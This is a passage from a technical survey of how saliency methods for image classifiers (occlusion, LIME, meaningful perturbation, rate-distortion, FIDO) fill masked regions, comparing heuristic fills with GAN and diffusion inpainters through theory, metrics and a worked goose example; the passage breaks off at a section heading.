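# Generative inpainting as the fill for masked regions in image classifier explanations

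## How explanations remove part of an image, and what an inpainter does

Generative inpainting uses a trained model to fill a missing region of an image with content that fits the rest. Photo editors use it to remove strangers from snapshots. Researchers also use it to explain image classifiers, by hiding part of an image, filling the gap with the inpainter, and seeing how the classifier's prediction changes. Older explanation methods fill the gap with gray, blur or random noise, which take very little computation. Whether a more realistic fill gives a better explanation is hard to settle, and the answer depends on how these methods work.

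An image classifier takes a grid of pixels and returns a list of probabilities, one for each class in a fixed set. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, trained a classifier on 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, so its output is a thousand numbers that add up to one. These numbers don't show why the classifier favors one class over another. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, imagine a dataset in which only the polar bear photographs contain snow. A classifier could score perfectly on polar bears by detecting snow and ignoring the bear, and its accuracy would not reveal this.

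A saliency map is a heatmap that scores each pixel or region by its importance to one prediction. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gives an example in which ResNet-50, a common classifier, also found evidence of a cow in a photograph of several sheep. The map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. Such a map makes a causal claim that the probability of "cow" would have been lower without that region. The obvious test is to remove the region and check whether the probability falls.

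Unfortunately there is no way to take it away. The network needs a number for every pixel, and every number is a color; zero is black, or gray after the usual preprocessing. So removal always means replacement:

x' = z·x + (1 − z)·fill

Here x is the original image and x' is the altered one. The mask z has one entry per pixel, which is 1 where the original pixel stays and 0 where new pixel values, called the fill, replace it. An explanation method of this kind therefore involves two separate decisions, which pixels to replace and what to replace them with, and the resulting map depends on both.

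### Where to put the hole

The simplest mask is a square. Zeiler and Fergus slid a gray square across an image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and if the ball was still visible, the top prediction became "tennis ball". At most other positions, the top prediction stayed "pomeranian".

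*Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019) uses a 29 × 29 patch that moves 3 pixels at a time across a 224 × 224 image. This gives 66 positions across and 66 down, so the classifier runs on 4,356 altered images. The score at each position is the original probability minus the probability with the patch there, and the heatmap is the 66 × 66 grid of scores enlarged to the size of the image. The method's weakness is that it tests only one place at a time. If a photograph contains two dogs, covering either one may not change the probability of "dog", and both dogs will then look unimportant on the map.

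LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) hides several places at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work on any classifier, for text as well as images. For an image, LIME first cuts the picture into superpixels, small connected groups of similar pixels that it treats as single units. It then makes many copies of the picture with a random set of superpixels grayed out in each, and runs every copy through the classifier. Finally it fits a linear model g to the results by minimizing

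Σ π(z)·(f(x') − g(z))²

where the sum runs over the copies, f(x') is the probability from the classifier, and z now has one entry per superpixel. The factor π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D between a copy and the original grows, so lightly altered copies count for more. The weight that g gives to a superpixel is that superpixel's importance.

Suppose an image has three superpixels, and the classifier gives "dog" a score of 0.90 on the full picture, 0.20 without the face, 0.85 without the ball and 0.90 without the grass. The linear model that fits these four results has weights of 0.70 for the face, 0.05 for the ball and 0 for the grass. In real use, LIME samples only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations. Agarwal and Nguyen ran it with its default of 50 superpixels and 1,000 copies, and 50 superpixels allow about 10¹⁵ combinations.

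In the original version of LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues first selected a small number of superpixels with a sparse regression and then computed their weights by least squares. One explanation for Google's Inception network took them around ten minutes. According to *Inpainting Insights* (Lindl, Chaves and Garreau, 2026), the current software by default fills each removed superpixel with its own mean color and fits the weights with ridge regression, which shrinks all of them a little instead of forcing most to zero. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) applies the same basic method to classifiers of document images and concentrates on segmentation, since LIME can only assign importance to the regions that the segmentation supplies.

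*Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2017) searches for the best mask, which neither the patch nor LIME does. It adjusts the mask step by step with gradient descent. To make that possible, Fong and Vedaldi let z take any value between 0 and 1, so a pixel can be partly original and partly fill. They proposed two versions of the search.

The deletion objective looks for the smallest region whose replacement makes the class score collapse, which later authors call the smallest deletion region, or SDR. In symbols, it minimizes

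λ·‖1 − z‖₁ + f_c(x')

The first term adds up how much of the image the mask replaces, at a price of λ per pixel, and f_c is the score of class c. The preservation objective runs the other way. It looks for the smallest region that keeps the score high when everything else is replaced, the smallest supporting region or SSR, and minimizes

λ·‖z‖₁ − f_c(x')

The deletion and preservation searches often find different pixels. Dabkowski and Gal ran both on a photograph of seals. The preservation search found a tiny region containing part of one seal's face and its whiskers, from which the classifier was still over 90% confident. The deletion region was far larger because it had to cover every seal in the picture to remove the evidence for "seal". In deletion, the fill usually has to supply some background where an object was, while in preservation it may have to supply nearly a whole picture around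 a fragment.

An unconstrained search tends to find masks that exploit quirks of the network. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's examples, the mask should have deleted a pole but instead added sharp, unnatural marks to the sky, which were enough to destroy the prediction. Their remedies all make the mask less finely detailed. They optimized a coarse 28 × 28 mask and enlarged it, penalized abrupt changes between neighboring entries (total variation), and shifted the image by a few random pixels at each of 300 steps so that no solution could depend on exact alignment.

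Masks learned under these restraints can be informative. For an image of the class "chocolate sauce", the mask covered the spoon and not the jar full of sauce. Fong and Vedaldi blurred each by hand and found that the spoon mattered more. They suspected that ImageNet's chocolate sauce pictures contain more spoons than jars, and a look through some of the pictures seemed to support this. For a truck, the mask covered the upper half. A rival method had highlighted the back bumper, but blurring the bumper raised the probability of the truck class from 0.717 to 0.850.

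### What to put in it: the heuristic fills

A heuristic fill follows a fixed rule. Common fills are a constant color (black, white, gray or the mean color of the training images), random noise, and a blurred copy of the original. Fong and Vedaldi wanted edits that look natural, but said they settled for constant color, noise and blur because they had no access to the process that generates images. In *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison*, Brunke, Agrawal and George (2021) searched the literature for a principle that guides the choice among these fills and found none.

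An ideal fill would carry no information, but real fills do. Dabkowski and Gal point out that a green fill may suggest grass and so raise the probability of animals that usually stand on grass, such as giraffes. Shape can also mislead. Petsiuk and colleagues note that a classifier may label an oval piece of a photograph on a plain canvas as "balloon".

Blur avoids hard edges but leaves too much of the image behind, especially in scenes like seashores and mountains, which are mostly broad, smooth areas. Brunke and colleagues used a blur with a radius of 10 pixels because, they said, it reduces the class probability to about zero. But when Agarwal and Nguyen blurred 2,000 entire images at that radius, they found an average confidence of 0.32, compared with 0.001 for chance among a thousand classes. Their measurement seems safer to rely on, and it means that the classifier can still recognize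 the object in many images after this blur.

The broader complaint is that heuristic fills produce out-of-distribution images, meaning images unlike any in the classifier's training data, so its output on them is hard to interpret. Agarwal and Nguyen illustrate this with a photograph of a freight car, which the classifier labeled correctly with probability 0.832. Covering part of the car with a gray patch lowered that probability to 0.391. Graying out random superpixels in the background, with the car still in view, lowered it to 0.003. This larger drop probably occurred because the training data had no images full of gray shards, so it is weak evidence that the background matters far more than the car.

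The freight car is a single example, but the paper also reports a count over 200 images, with 500 grayed LIME copies of each. About a fifth of the 100,000 copies had "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or "hen-of-the-wood" (a ruffled mushroom) as their top label, though the original photographs had nothing to do with puzzles. This especially hurts LIME, because its linear model has hardly any variation to fit if the correct class scores near zero in almost every copy, whichever superpixels are missing.

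Changing how masked regions are filled can change the explanation map. Brunke and colleagues tested this on RISE, the method of Petsiuk and colleagues, which averages thousands of random masks, each weighted by the class probability the classifier gives the masked image. They compared black, gray, white and blurred fills, and kept only images on which repeated runs agreed, so random sampling did not explain the differences. In their examples, a bird's left wing stood out with one fill and its feet with another. This shows that some of what a map highlights comes from the fill, though it doesn't show which map is right.

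Lindl and colleagues tried eight rules for filling a superpixel with a single color in LIME, including the mean color of the neighboring superpixels and the median color along the image border. On a photograph of an adhesive bandage (ImageNet's "band-aid" class), none of the eight ranked the bandage as the most important superpixel. They give two reasons. The replacement color can be close to the original, in which case little changes, and the outline of a superpixel can reveal what was inside it. They already knew that LIME's default fails on this image, so the result shows that such failures exist but is little evidence of how common they are.

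### How an inpainter fills a hole

An inpainter predicts the missing pixels instead of filling them by a fixed rule. During training, the network receives a photograph with a hole cut at random, along with a map of the hole. The original photograph is the correct answer, so nobody has to label the data.

The simplest way to score the network's attempts is a reconstruction loss, which compares the painted pixels with the original ones. But a hole can usually be filled in many plausible ways, and a network trained only on this loss paints their average, which is blurry. Most inpainters therefore add an adversarial loss, the idea behind generative adversarial networks (GANs). A second network trains alongside the inpainter to tell real image content from painted content, and the inpainter learns to make its content harder to distinguish.

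An inpainter learns to reproduce the original photograph, including any object in it. If a hole covers half a dog, the best possible fill in training is the other half of the dog. So when an explanation method uses an inpainter to fill a hole, the inpainter removes an object only if the hole leaves no sign that the object was there.

The first inpainter to see much use in this field was DeepFill, introduced by Yu, Lin and colleagues (2018) in *Generative Image Inpainting with Contextual Attention*. They trained it on 256 × 256 pixel images with a random rectangle missing, and released versions for ImageNet and for Places2, a large collection of scenes. Its first network, trained with reconstruction loss alone, produces a rough fill. Its second network refines that fill and is trained with two adversarial critics, one applied to the whole image and the other only to the filled part.

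The distinctive component is contextual attention. Ordinary convolutional networks build each pixel from its near neighbors and are bad at using distant parts of the image. The attention layer compares each small patch inside the hole with patches from the visible part of the image, turns the similarities into weights, and rebuilds the patch as a weighted mix of visible ones. A parallel branch without attention lets the network generate content found nowhere else in the picture. Yu and colleagues also reduced the weight of the reconstruction loss toward the middle of the hole, multiplying it by 0.99 for each pixel of distance from the nearest visible one. A pixel 50 steps in counts for about 0.61 of a pixel at the edge, which makes sense because the original photograph is least predictable in the middle. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (Chang, Creager and colleagues,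 2018) soon used the model in the first mask optimizer with a GAN fill.

*Resolution-robust Large Mask Inpainting with Fourier Convolutions* (Suvorov, Logacheva and colleagues, 2021) introduced LaMa, short for large mask inpainting, which is newer than DeepFill. Both models fill a hole in a single forward pass, and both were trained with an adversarial loss, so it is misleading to call LaMa a feed-forward network and DeepFill a GAN, as people sometimes do to contrast them. They differ in architecture and in the holes used in training.

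A standard convolution covers only a few pixels at a time, so in the middle of a wide hole the early layers have only missing pixels to work with. LaMa addresses this with fast Fourier convolutions, which send part of the signal through a Fourier transform. The transform re-expresses the image as a sum of waves that each span its full width. The network processes these waves and transforms them back, so every location can draw on the entire image from the first layers on. This helps most with repeating structures such as windows, bricks and chain-link fences. Suvorov and colleagues also gave LaMa one stage instead of DeepFill's two and trained it on large, wide holes.

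LaMa outperformed DeepFill v2, the successor to Yu and colleagues' model, on scenes from the Places collection. The comparison used Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far the statistics of inpainted images are from those of real ones, so lower values are better. LaMa scored 2.21 against 5.20 on wide holes and 0.63 against 1.06 on narrow ones. It still performs poorly on images with strong perspective. It was trained on photographs of scenes and celebrity faces, not on the object-centered ImageNet pictures used to train most of the classifiers in this literature.

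Diffusion models start from random noise and gradually remove it, so each run can give a different plausible fill. *RePaint* (Lugmayr, Danelljan and colleagues, 2022) applied them to holes of any shape. Diffusion models are slow because they take many steps, and Lindl and colleagues decided against them for that reason, since one LIME explanation typically needs a thousand filled images.

GAN inpainters mostly produce a single fill for a given hole. Lugmayr and colleagues consider them good at textures, and therefore at extending a background or removing an object, but weak at generating new meaningful content. If that is right, GAN inpainters should suit the deletion objective better than the preservation objective.

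### How researchers score a saliency map

Nobody knows what the classifier relied on in a photograph, so a saliency map can't be checked against a correct one. Researchers use proxies instead, and three recur throughout the work on inpainted fills.

Localization error measures how well the map matches the object's location. The analyst keeps the pixels above some threshold, draws the tightest box around them, and compares it with a box that a person drew around the object. Their intersection over union is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. An image counts as an error if this value is under 0.5, and the score is the share of images with errors.

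If the salient box lies inside the object box and covers 40% of it, the shared area is the salient box and the combined area is the object box, so the overlap is 0.4 and the image counts as an error. A map that correctly picks out a bird's head because the classifier relies on the head can fail this way. Fong and Vedaldi said they did not expect a method that looks for minimal regions to be especially competitive here. Petsiuk and colleagues add that if a classifier recognizes cars partly by the road, an accurate map will include the road and score lower as a result.

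Low errors on this scale are also easier to reach than they seem, because ImageNet objects tend to be large and central. Dabkowski and Gal found that using the same centered box for every image, covering half its area, gives an error of 46.3%. In Fong and Vedaldi's tests, the sliding patch did worse than that, with an error between 48.6% and 51.2%, while their own masks had an error between 43.1% and 44.0%. These ranges come from different rules for setting the threshold. For one older gradient-based method, the choice of rule moved the error from 46.0% to 41.7%, so a difference of a point or two between methods may not mean that one is better.

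The saliency metric, which Dabkowski and Gal introduced, asks whether the salient box is enough for the classifier on its own. The analyst crops the image to the box, enlarges the crop to full size and runs it through the classifier. With a for the box's share of the image and p for the class probability of the crop, the score is

log(max(a, 0.05)) − log(p)

and lower is better. A box of 30% of the image with probability 0.9 scores about −1.10. A box of 4% with probability 0.5 counts as 5% because of the floor, and scores about −2.30. The small box wins comfortably even though the classifier is much less sure of it. Low probabilities can still be ruinous: the 30% box with a probability of 0.01 would score +3.40. Cases like that pull averages above zero, which is why even the human-drawn boxes average 0.284 in Dabkowski and Gal's test, against 0.645 for the central box and 1.366 for the whole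 image.

This metric and localization error can rank the same maps differently. *Black-Box Saliency Map Generation Using Bayesian Optimisation* (2020) observes that a map of a dog's face gets a better saliency metric score than a map of the whole dog, since the face is enough for classification. Suppose the bird's box takes up half the image and the head takes up 40% of that box, or 20% of the image. If the classifier gives the head alone a probability of 0.9 and the whole bird 0.95, the head scores −1.50 and the whole bird −0.64. Lower is better on the saliency metric, so the head map scores better, but it counts as an error in localization.

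Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the deletion metric, which scores finished maps and is separate from the deletion objective that produces them. Pixels are removed in order from most to least salient, and the score is the area under the curve of class probability against the fraction removed. A good map should make the probability fall sharply early on, so a smaller area is better. If the probability falls in a straight line from 0.9 to zero over the first 20% of pixels, the area is 0.09. If the same fall takes 60% of the pixels, the area is 0.27.

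This test also has to replace the pixels it removes, and the standard choice is a constant gray. Petsiuk and colleagues considered blur but rejected it because a good classifier can reconstruct a small blurred patch from its surroundings, and they wanted the test to fool the classifier as quickly as possible. That is a reasonable aim for a stress test, but it brings the out-of-distribution problem into the scoring. A map could score well by ranking first the pixels that most disrupt the classifier's output when grayed, whether or not they show the object. When someone uses this metric to compare a map made with gray fills against one made with an inpainter, both maps are scored on gray-filled images.

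## What theory predicts when the fill is realistic

A perfect inpainter, given a photograph with a hole in it, would produce each possible content exactly as often as that content occurs in real photographs with the same visible part. No such model exists, but it is fairly easy to work out what a saliency map made with one would measure. This differs somewhat from what most people take a saliency map to show, and much of the argument over inpainted fills comes from that difference.

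### The average over plausible contents

Call the visible part of the image v and the hidden part h. To get the probability of class c from v alone, take every possible h, find the class probability with that h in place, and average the results:

p(c | v) = E[p(c | v, h)]

The average weights each content h by p(h | v), its probability given the visible part. This is the law of total probability, and Chang and colleagues built their method on it. They treat the hidden region as unobserved by the classifier and use an inpainter to approximate p(h | v), which nobody can compute exactly for photographs. If p(c | v) is close to the original score, the hidden region added little information beyond what the visible part provides.

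The equation holds exactly only if the classifier's output is the true probability of the class given the full image. Real classifiers don't meet this condition, but the average is still the best prediction, in terms of squared error, of the classifier's output from the visible part alone.

A gray fill instead gives the classifier's output for one particular out-of-distribution image. A middle course is to ignore v and fill the hole with content from other photographs chosen at random. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) list both of these, along with the conditional average, as standard ways to define the absence of a feature. They note that random content and the conditional average agree only when the features are independent, which is far from true of pixels in a photograph.

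### A goose on water

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. An image shows a goose's head, its body and the water around it. The classifier gives "goose" a score of 0.95 when the head and body are both visible, 0.80 with only the head, 0.50 with only the body and 0.02 with neither. The water does not affect the score. The classifier's training images had no gray patches, and any amount of gray multiplies the score by 0.6.

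The inpainter redraws a missing head from the body 90% of the time and a missing body from the head 80% of the time. It paints a whole goose 10% of the time when only the water is visible. In the remaining cases it paints plain background. Filling the water changes nothing.

If the head is hidden, the score with gray is 0.50 × 0.6 = 0.30. With the inpainter, it is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.905. The other cases work the same way:

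| Region filled | Score with gray | Drop with gray | Score with inpainter | Drop with inpainter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.905 | 0.045 |
| Body | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Water | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Head and body | 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.11 | 0.84 |

Both fills rank the head above the body and the body above the water, but neither column of drops cleanly measures what the classifier uses. If someone could erase the head without a trace, the score would fall from 0.95 to 0.50, a drop of 0.45. Erasing the body this way would lower the score by 0.15, and erasing the water would not change it. The drops with the gray fill are larger by 0.20 for the head, 0.32 for the body and 0.38 for the water because the gray patch itself lowers the score, so the water's entire drop comes from the patch.

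The inpainter's drops contain no such penalty, but they are much smaller than the clean ones. The drop for the head is 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.045, because the inpainter fails to restore the head in only a tenth of cases, and the drop for the body is 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03. Each drop is therefore the product of how much the classifier relies on a region and how hard that region is to guess from its surroundings. A small drop can mean that the classifier relies little on the region, that the region is easy to guess, or both.

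In *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers*, Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) avoided inpainting GANs because, they argued, when a mask leaves something out, it is hard to tell whether the classifier didn't need it or the GAN could easily paint it back. Their example is a GAN that always paints a car when the visible part shows a traffic light.

The value 0.045 correctly measures what the head adds to the rest of the picture, since a goose's body already implies a head. But it is badly misleading as a guide to which pixels the classifier uses.

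Dabkowski and Gal's imagined dataset, in which only the polar bear photographs contain snow, is a case of this second kind. If the snow is masked, a perfect inpainter trained on this dataset paints snow back around the bear. The score then stays the same even for a classifier that detects only snow, so the explanation misses the shortcut it was supposed to expose. An inpainter trained on a broader collection, with some bears in zoos, would do better because it would sometimes paint concrete instead.

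### One fill in place of the average

Filling in the missing head lowers the score by 0.045 on average, but a single random fill gives a drop of zero nine times out of ten and 0.45 the other time. With both head and body missing, one fill gives a score of either 0.02 or 0.95, while the average is 0.11. These errors are large for a method that ranks regions by their drops.

Averaging more samples reduces the error if the inpainter varies its output. For the missing head, the standard deviation of one sample is 0.135, and averaging 64 samples brings the typical error down to about 0.017. But most GAN inpainters hardly vary their output. If one always paints the most likely content, it redraws the head every time and the drop is exactly zero. Running it again doesn't reveal this bias, because the result is always the same.

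Chang and colleagues get variety from the masks instead. Their optimizer draws a batch of random masks at each step and fills each one separately. Batches smaller than four gave unsatisfactory maps, which they attributed to noisy gradients. Averaging over many different holes helps the search, but it doesn't provide varied fills for any particular hole.

Averaging the pictures instead of the scores doesn't solve the problem either, because the classifier's score for a blurry average can be far from its average score for the heads.

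### Opposite effects on the two kinds of mask

Suppose a preservation search must keep the goose score above 0.9. With the inpainter, keeping only the head is enough, because the average score is 0.92 when everything else is filled. Keeping only the body would also pass, at 0.905, so the search should return whichever region is smaller. With a gray fill, no mask that replaces any part of the image can score above 0.57, so the search has to keep the whole image.

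If a deletion search must push the score below 0.4, covering the head with gray is enough, since the score falls to 0.30. The inpainter restores the head from the body, or the body from the head, so the mask must cover both before the score falls to 0.11. A realistic fill can therefore shrink preservation masks and enlarge deletion masks, because whatever stays visible helps the inpainter restore the rest.

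Researchers have proved a similar pattern for classifiers of tables, where the features are entries such as age or occupation. In *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, Gorji and Rubin (2021) call a set of feature values a sufficient reason if every possible input with those values gets the same class and no smaller part of the set guarantees this. If doctors never prescribe drugs A and B together, for example, the reason "A prescribed and B not prescribed" shortens to "A prescribed". Gorji and Rubin proved that ruling out impossible inputs never requires a longer sufficient reason and sometimes allows a much shorter one.

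*Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2022) proved the counterpart result for class-changing sets, the smallest sets of features that someone can alter to get a different class. Ruling out impossible inputs can make these sets larger but never smaller, because a class-changing set needs an allowed input with a different class, and that is harder to find when fewer inputs are allowed. A sufficient set has to work for every allowed input, so having fewer of them makes this easier.

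One of Yu and colleagues' examples resembles the goose example. A classifier predicts a low income for a man whose record lists him as separated and "not in family". If any combination of entries is possible, the sufficient set is marital status, relationship and sex, and changing the marital status to "married" flips the prediction. But in the data, every man who is "not in family" is separated, so marital status drops out of the sufficient set because relationship and sex imply it. Changing marital status alone also no longer flips the prediction, and the relationship entry has to change with it.

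They also measured the effect on real tabular data. For small neural networks trained on the "adult" census data, the smallest sufficient sets shrank from an average of 7.51 features to 3.00, and the smallest class-changing sets grew from 1.40 to 2.15. The other two model types they tested showed the same pattern.

These proofs don't apply directly to image masks. They concern what happens for every allowed input or for at least one, while mask optimizers use average scores, for which there is no such guarantee. Petsiuk and colleagues observed that an oval fragment on a plain canvas can look like a balloon. If the photograph does show a balloon, a small oval piece of it on gray might be enough for the classifier to recognize it. An inpainter might instead put a table around the piece and make it look like a plate, and the preservation mask would then have to grow.

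The prediction is most likely to hold when the heuristic fill itself lowers the score, as it did for the freight car. Another of Gorji and Rubin's results offers some support for this. They found that counting every impossible input as outside the class gives the least succinct reasons of all the options. Gray patches that lower the score of any image they are added to come close to doing the same.

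Masks can also move to different features as they shrink. Yu and colleagues describe a classifier that takes a majority vote over three yes-or-no features, and an input with two yeses and a no. Suppose that in the data the third feature is "no" only when the other two are "yes". Then the third feature is a sufficient explanation by itself, even though its own vote goes against the outcome. Something similar could happen in the goose example. If the inpainter, given only the water, painted a goose 99% of the time, the average score would be 0.94. A preservation search could then return the water, which the classifier ignores. This seems to me a more serious problem than masks of the wrong size.

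The size of a deletion mask also depends on how far the score has to fall. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) sets a strict standard, that hiding a necessary region must lower the output to its average when the whole image is hidden. For a perfect inpainter and a perfect classifier, that average is the share of all photographs that show a goose, or about one in a thousand if the thousand ImageNet classes are equally common. With the head and body hidden, the score is still 0.11 because water makes a goose more likely, so by this standard the mask has to cover the water too.

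### Rate-distortion explanations

Lossy compression, as in a JPEG file, stores as little data as possible while limiting the damage to the picture. Rate-distortion explanations apply the same trade-off to a classifier. They look for the smallest set of pixels to keep such that replacing all the others changes the output very little. Heiß, Levie and colleagues (2020), in *In-Distribution Interpretability for Challenging Modalities*, credit the idea to MacDonald and colleagues, who replaced the other pixels with random noise. Heiß and colleagues replaced them with the output of a trained inpainting network G:

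x' = z·x + (1 − z)·G(x, z, n)

Here n is random noise that lets the network produce different fills for the same hole. With f for the classifier's output, the search minimizes

½·E[(f(x) − f(x'))²] + λ·‖z‖₁

The first term is the distortion, averaged over fills, and the second is a penalty for keeping pixels. This is close to the preservation objective, but it penalizes a rise in the score as well as a fall. It also squares each change before averaging, so fills that raise the score can't cancel out fills that lower it.

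The squaring makes a visible difference for the goose. The average scores are nearly the same, 0.92 when only the head is kept and 0.905 when only the body is kept. But the distortions are 0.002 and 0.010, so keeping the head is more than four times better by that measure. With gray fill instead of the inpainter, keeping only the head gives a distortion of 0.110.

Finding the best mask exactly is infeasible for a photograph. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) notes that an exact search of this type has to examine all 2^d subsets of d features. Heiß and colleagues describe three shortcuts. The first is gradient descent on a mask whose values can lie between 0 and 1, as in Fong and Vedaldi's search. Partly kept pixels are awkward for an inpainter, though, because it has to be told whether each pixel is visible. The second, which Chang and colleagues also use, learns a probability of keeping each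 pixel and samples all-or-nothing masks from these probabilities. The third is a greedy search that adds one feature at a time, which is practical only when there are few features.

Heiß and colleagues tested the method on sound and on maps of radio signals, not on photographs. For sound, they trained an inpainter on short notes from different instruments and used it to explain an instrument classifier. The explanation for one guitar note highlighted frequencies between 30 and 60 Hz, and the one for a bass note highlighted 100 to 230 Hz. Some frequencies mattered even though the note had almost no energy there, which suggests that the classifier also responds to the absence of energy at certain frequencies.

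They also found that the explanations gave less importance to stretches where the phase of the signal (the timing of its waves) changes smoothly with frequency. They took this partly as a sign that the classifier relies less on those stretches, but added that a few samples are enough to recognize a smooth change. As with the goose, a smooth stretch can look unimportant even if the classifier relies on it heavily, because it is easy to fill in from a few visible points.

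In the radio experiment, the explanation changed with the amount of inpainting. Heiß and colleagues wanted to explain why a network that estimates signal strength across a city, used here in place of a classifier, had predicted a shadow where the input map was missing a building. When they inpainted all the measurements outside the mask, the explanation picked out measurements inside the shadow. When they inpainted only 2.5% of them and set the rest to zero, it also picked out measurements just in front of the building. They treat these as answers to two different questions, which seems fair, but readers then can't tell which question an explanation answers unless they know which fill was used.

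*A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions* (Kolek, Nguyen et al., 2021) generalizes the method and compares four fills: a constant, noise, blur and an inpainting GAN. It classifies only the GAN as keeping the altered image close to real data, but its ImageNet experiments use Gaussian noise, with 64 samples per step. For a photograph of a duck, the pixel mask kept the lower part of the bird and various lines in the water but not the head. With a noise fill, it is hard to know whether the classifier uses those lines as evidence of a duck or whether they are an artifact of the noise.

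The cartoon paper has the larger image test. Its explanations are smoother because it masks wavelets, which are small wave patterns at different positions and scales that add up to the image. On 100 random ImageNet images, these masks preserved the classifier's output with fewer components than rival methods needed. But the paper used noise as the fill both to make the masks and to score them, and it leaves inpainting GANs to future work. So neither paper tests whether an inpainter improves rate-distortion explanations of photographs.

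### Imperfect inpainters

Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the inpainter limits their method, and they expect better generative models to ease that limit. They are right about estimating p(c | v), but the maps won't necessarily get better at showing what the classifier relies on.

An inpainter that never redraws any part of a goose and always paints clean background is a poor model of photographs, which rarely show a goose without its head. But its score drops exactly match the clean ones, at 0.45 for the head, 0.15 for the body and zero for the water. Its masks also differ from the perfect inpainter's. Keeping the score above 0.9 requires keeping both head and body, and pushing it below 0.4 requires hiding both, because hiding the head alone leaves it at 0.50.

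Real GAN inpainters may be closer to this background painter than to the perfect one, if Lugmayr and colleagues are right that these models extend textures well but struggle to generate new objects. Preservation masks would then shrink less than the theory predicts, which can only be checked by measuring them. The objection that inpainted explanations miss important pixels would also apply less to a weak inpainter than to a strong one.

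Real inpainters also leave seams and smears, which can lower the classifier's score much as a gray fill does and make a region look more important than it is. An inpainter that restores too much has the opposite effect, making the region look unimportant. DeepFill was trained to fill rectangles, but mask optimization tries scattered holes of every shape, and it may settle on a mask because the inpainter's errors there improve the objective.

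Chang and colleagues give one example with a real image of a goose. They found a small region that preserved the "goose" score when DeepFill filled everything else, then manually hid the parts of that region showing the head and body. The score dropped, so in this image at least, DeepFill could not fully make up for the missing parts using what remained.

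## Optimized masks with a GAN fill: the 2019 ImageNet experiments

FIDO, short for "fill-in the dropout", was the first mask optimizer with a GAN fill. Chang and colleagues presented it at the 2019 International Conference on Learning Representations. Dropout is a training technique that switches off random units of a neural network. FIDO instead switches off random pixels of an image, and an inpainter fills them in. Because the search works with any fill, Chang and colleagues could compare the maps it produced with DeepFill and with five simpler fills.

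### How the search works

FIDO learns a probability θ of keeping each pixel and uses these probabilities to sample binary masks, which suit an inpainter better than masks that partly keep pixels.

The search starts with θ at 0.5 for every pixel. Each step draws a batch of random masks, sampling each pixel independently according to its θ. The inpainter fills the missing pixels of every masked image, the classifier scores the results, and the search adjusts θ to improve the objective. After 300 steps, θ is the saliency map, and a pixel counts as salient if its θ is above 0.5.

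Chang and colleagues kept the maps smooth by optimizing a 56 × 56 grid of probabilities, enlarged to 224 × 224, and adding a small total variation penalty. The smaller grid reduced the number of values to learn from 50,176 to 3,136. Processing one image takes about a minute on a single graphics processor.

Sampling causes a technical problem, because a tiny change in θ usually leaves the sampled mask exactly as it was. FIDO gets around this with the Concrete relaxation, which replaces the coin flip with a steep but smooth curve:

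z = σ([log(θ/(1 − θ)) + log(u/(1 − u))] / T)

Here u is a random number between 0 and 1, σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and T is a temperature that sets how steep the curve is. FIDO uses T = 0.1. If θ is 0.7, a draw of u = 0.5 gives z = 0.9998, so the pixel is almost fully kept, while u = 0.1 gives practically zero. Only draws near 0.3 give intermediate values; u = 0.32 gives 0.72. Nearly every mask value is therefore close to 0 or 1, but z still changes smoothly with θ. The gradients are somewhat biased because they are computed for the smoothed masks instead of yes-or-no ones.

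The score s is the log-odds of the class, log p − log(1 − p), rather than the probability p, and this affects how large the masks get. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 have log-odds of 4.6 and 6.9. Because the size penalty λ is 0.001 per pixel, a preservation search will keep up to 2,300 more pixels, about 5% of the image, to raise the probability from 0.99 to 0.999, even though most people would consider the classifier certain at either value.

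With z = 1 for a kept pixel, the two objectives are those of Fong and Vedaldi, with s as the score and an average over the random masks and their fills:

deletion: E[s(x') + λ·‖1 − z‖₁]

preservation: E[−s(x') + λ·‖z‖₁]

The two penalties are reversed in the published paper. It defines z = 0 as a dropped pixel, but its deletion formula penalizes every pixel kept, so replacing the whole image would incur no penalty and would also destroy the score. Its preservation formula penalizes every pixel replaced, so the best mask would usually keep the whole image. Both penalties would be right if z = 1 marked a replaced pixel. The paper calls θ a dropout rate in places, so the error probably comes from mixing two conventions.

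The mistake seems to be only in the printed formula, not in the released code. When Agarwal and Nguyen ran that code with the preservation objective, the maps located objects much better than a box around the whole image does. Code that followed the printed formula would have marked nearly everything as salient.

### Why the maps come from preservation

Chang and colleagues first compared the two objectives on a few photographs, using the mean color and DeepFill as fills. The deletion maps had more specks away from the object, especially with the mean color.

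They suspect that deletion is too easy. A deletion search succeeds if the altered image resembles any of the other 999 classes, and small meaningless changes can often push a classifier toward one of them. People construct adversarial examples, images altered slightly to fool a classifier, in much the same way. A preservation search has to raise the score of one particular class, which is harder to do by accident.

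This is a good argument against deletion with a gray fill, but a weaker one against deletion with an inpainter, which should leave fewer meaningless changes to exploit. The authors also suggest that background texture may be easier for an inpainter to produce, though Agarwal and Nguyen later objected that DeepFill pastes bits of the object into the background when only the object is visible.

The comparison was made by eye. All of FIDO's later experiments use preservation, so they can't test the prediction that a realistic fill enlarges deletion masks.

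### Six fills, one search

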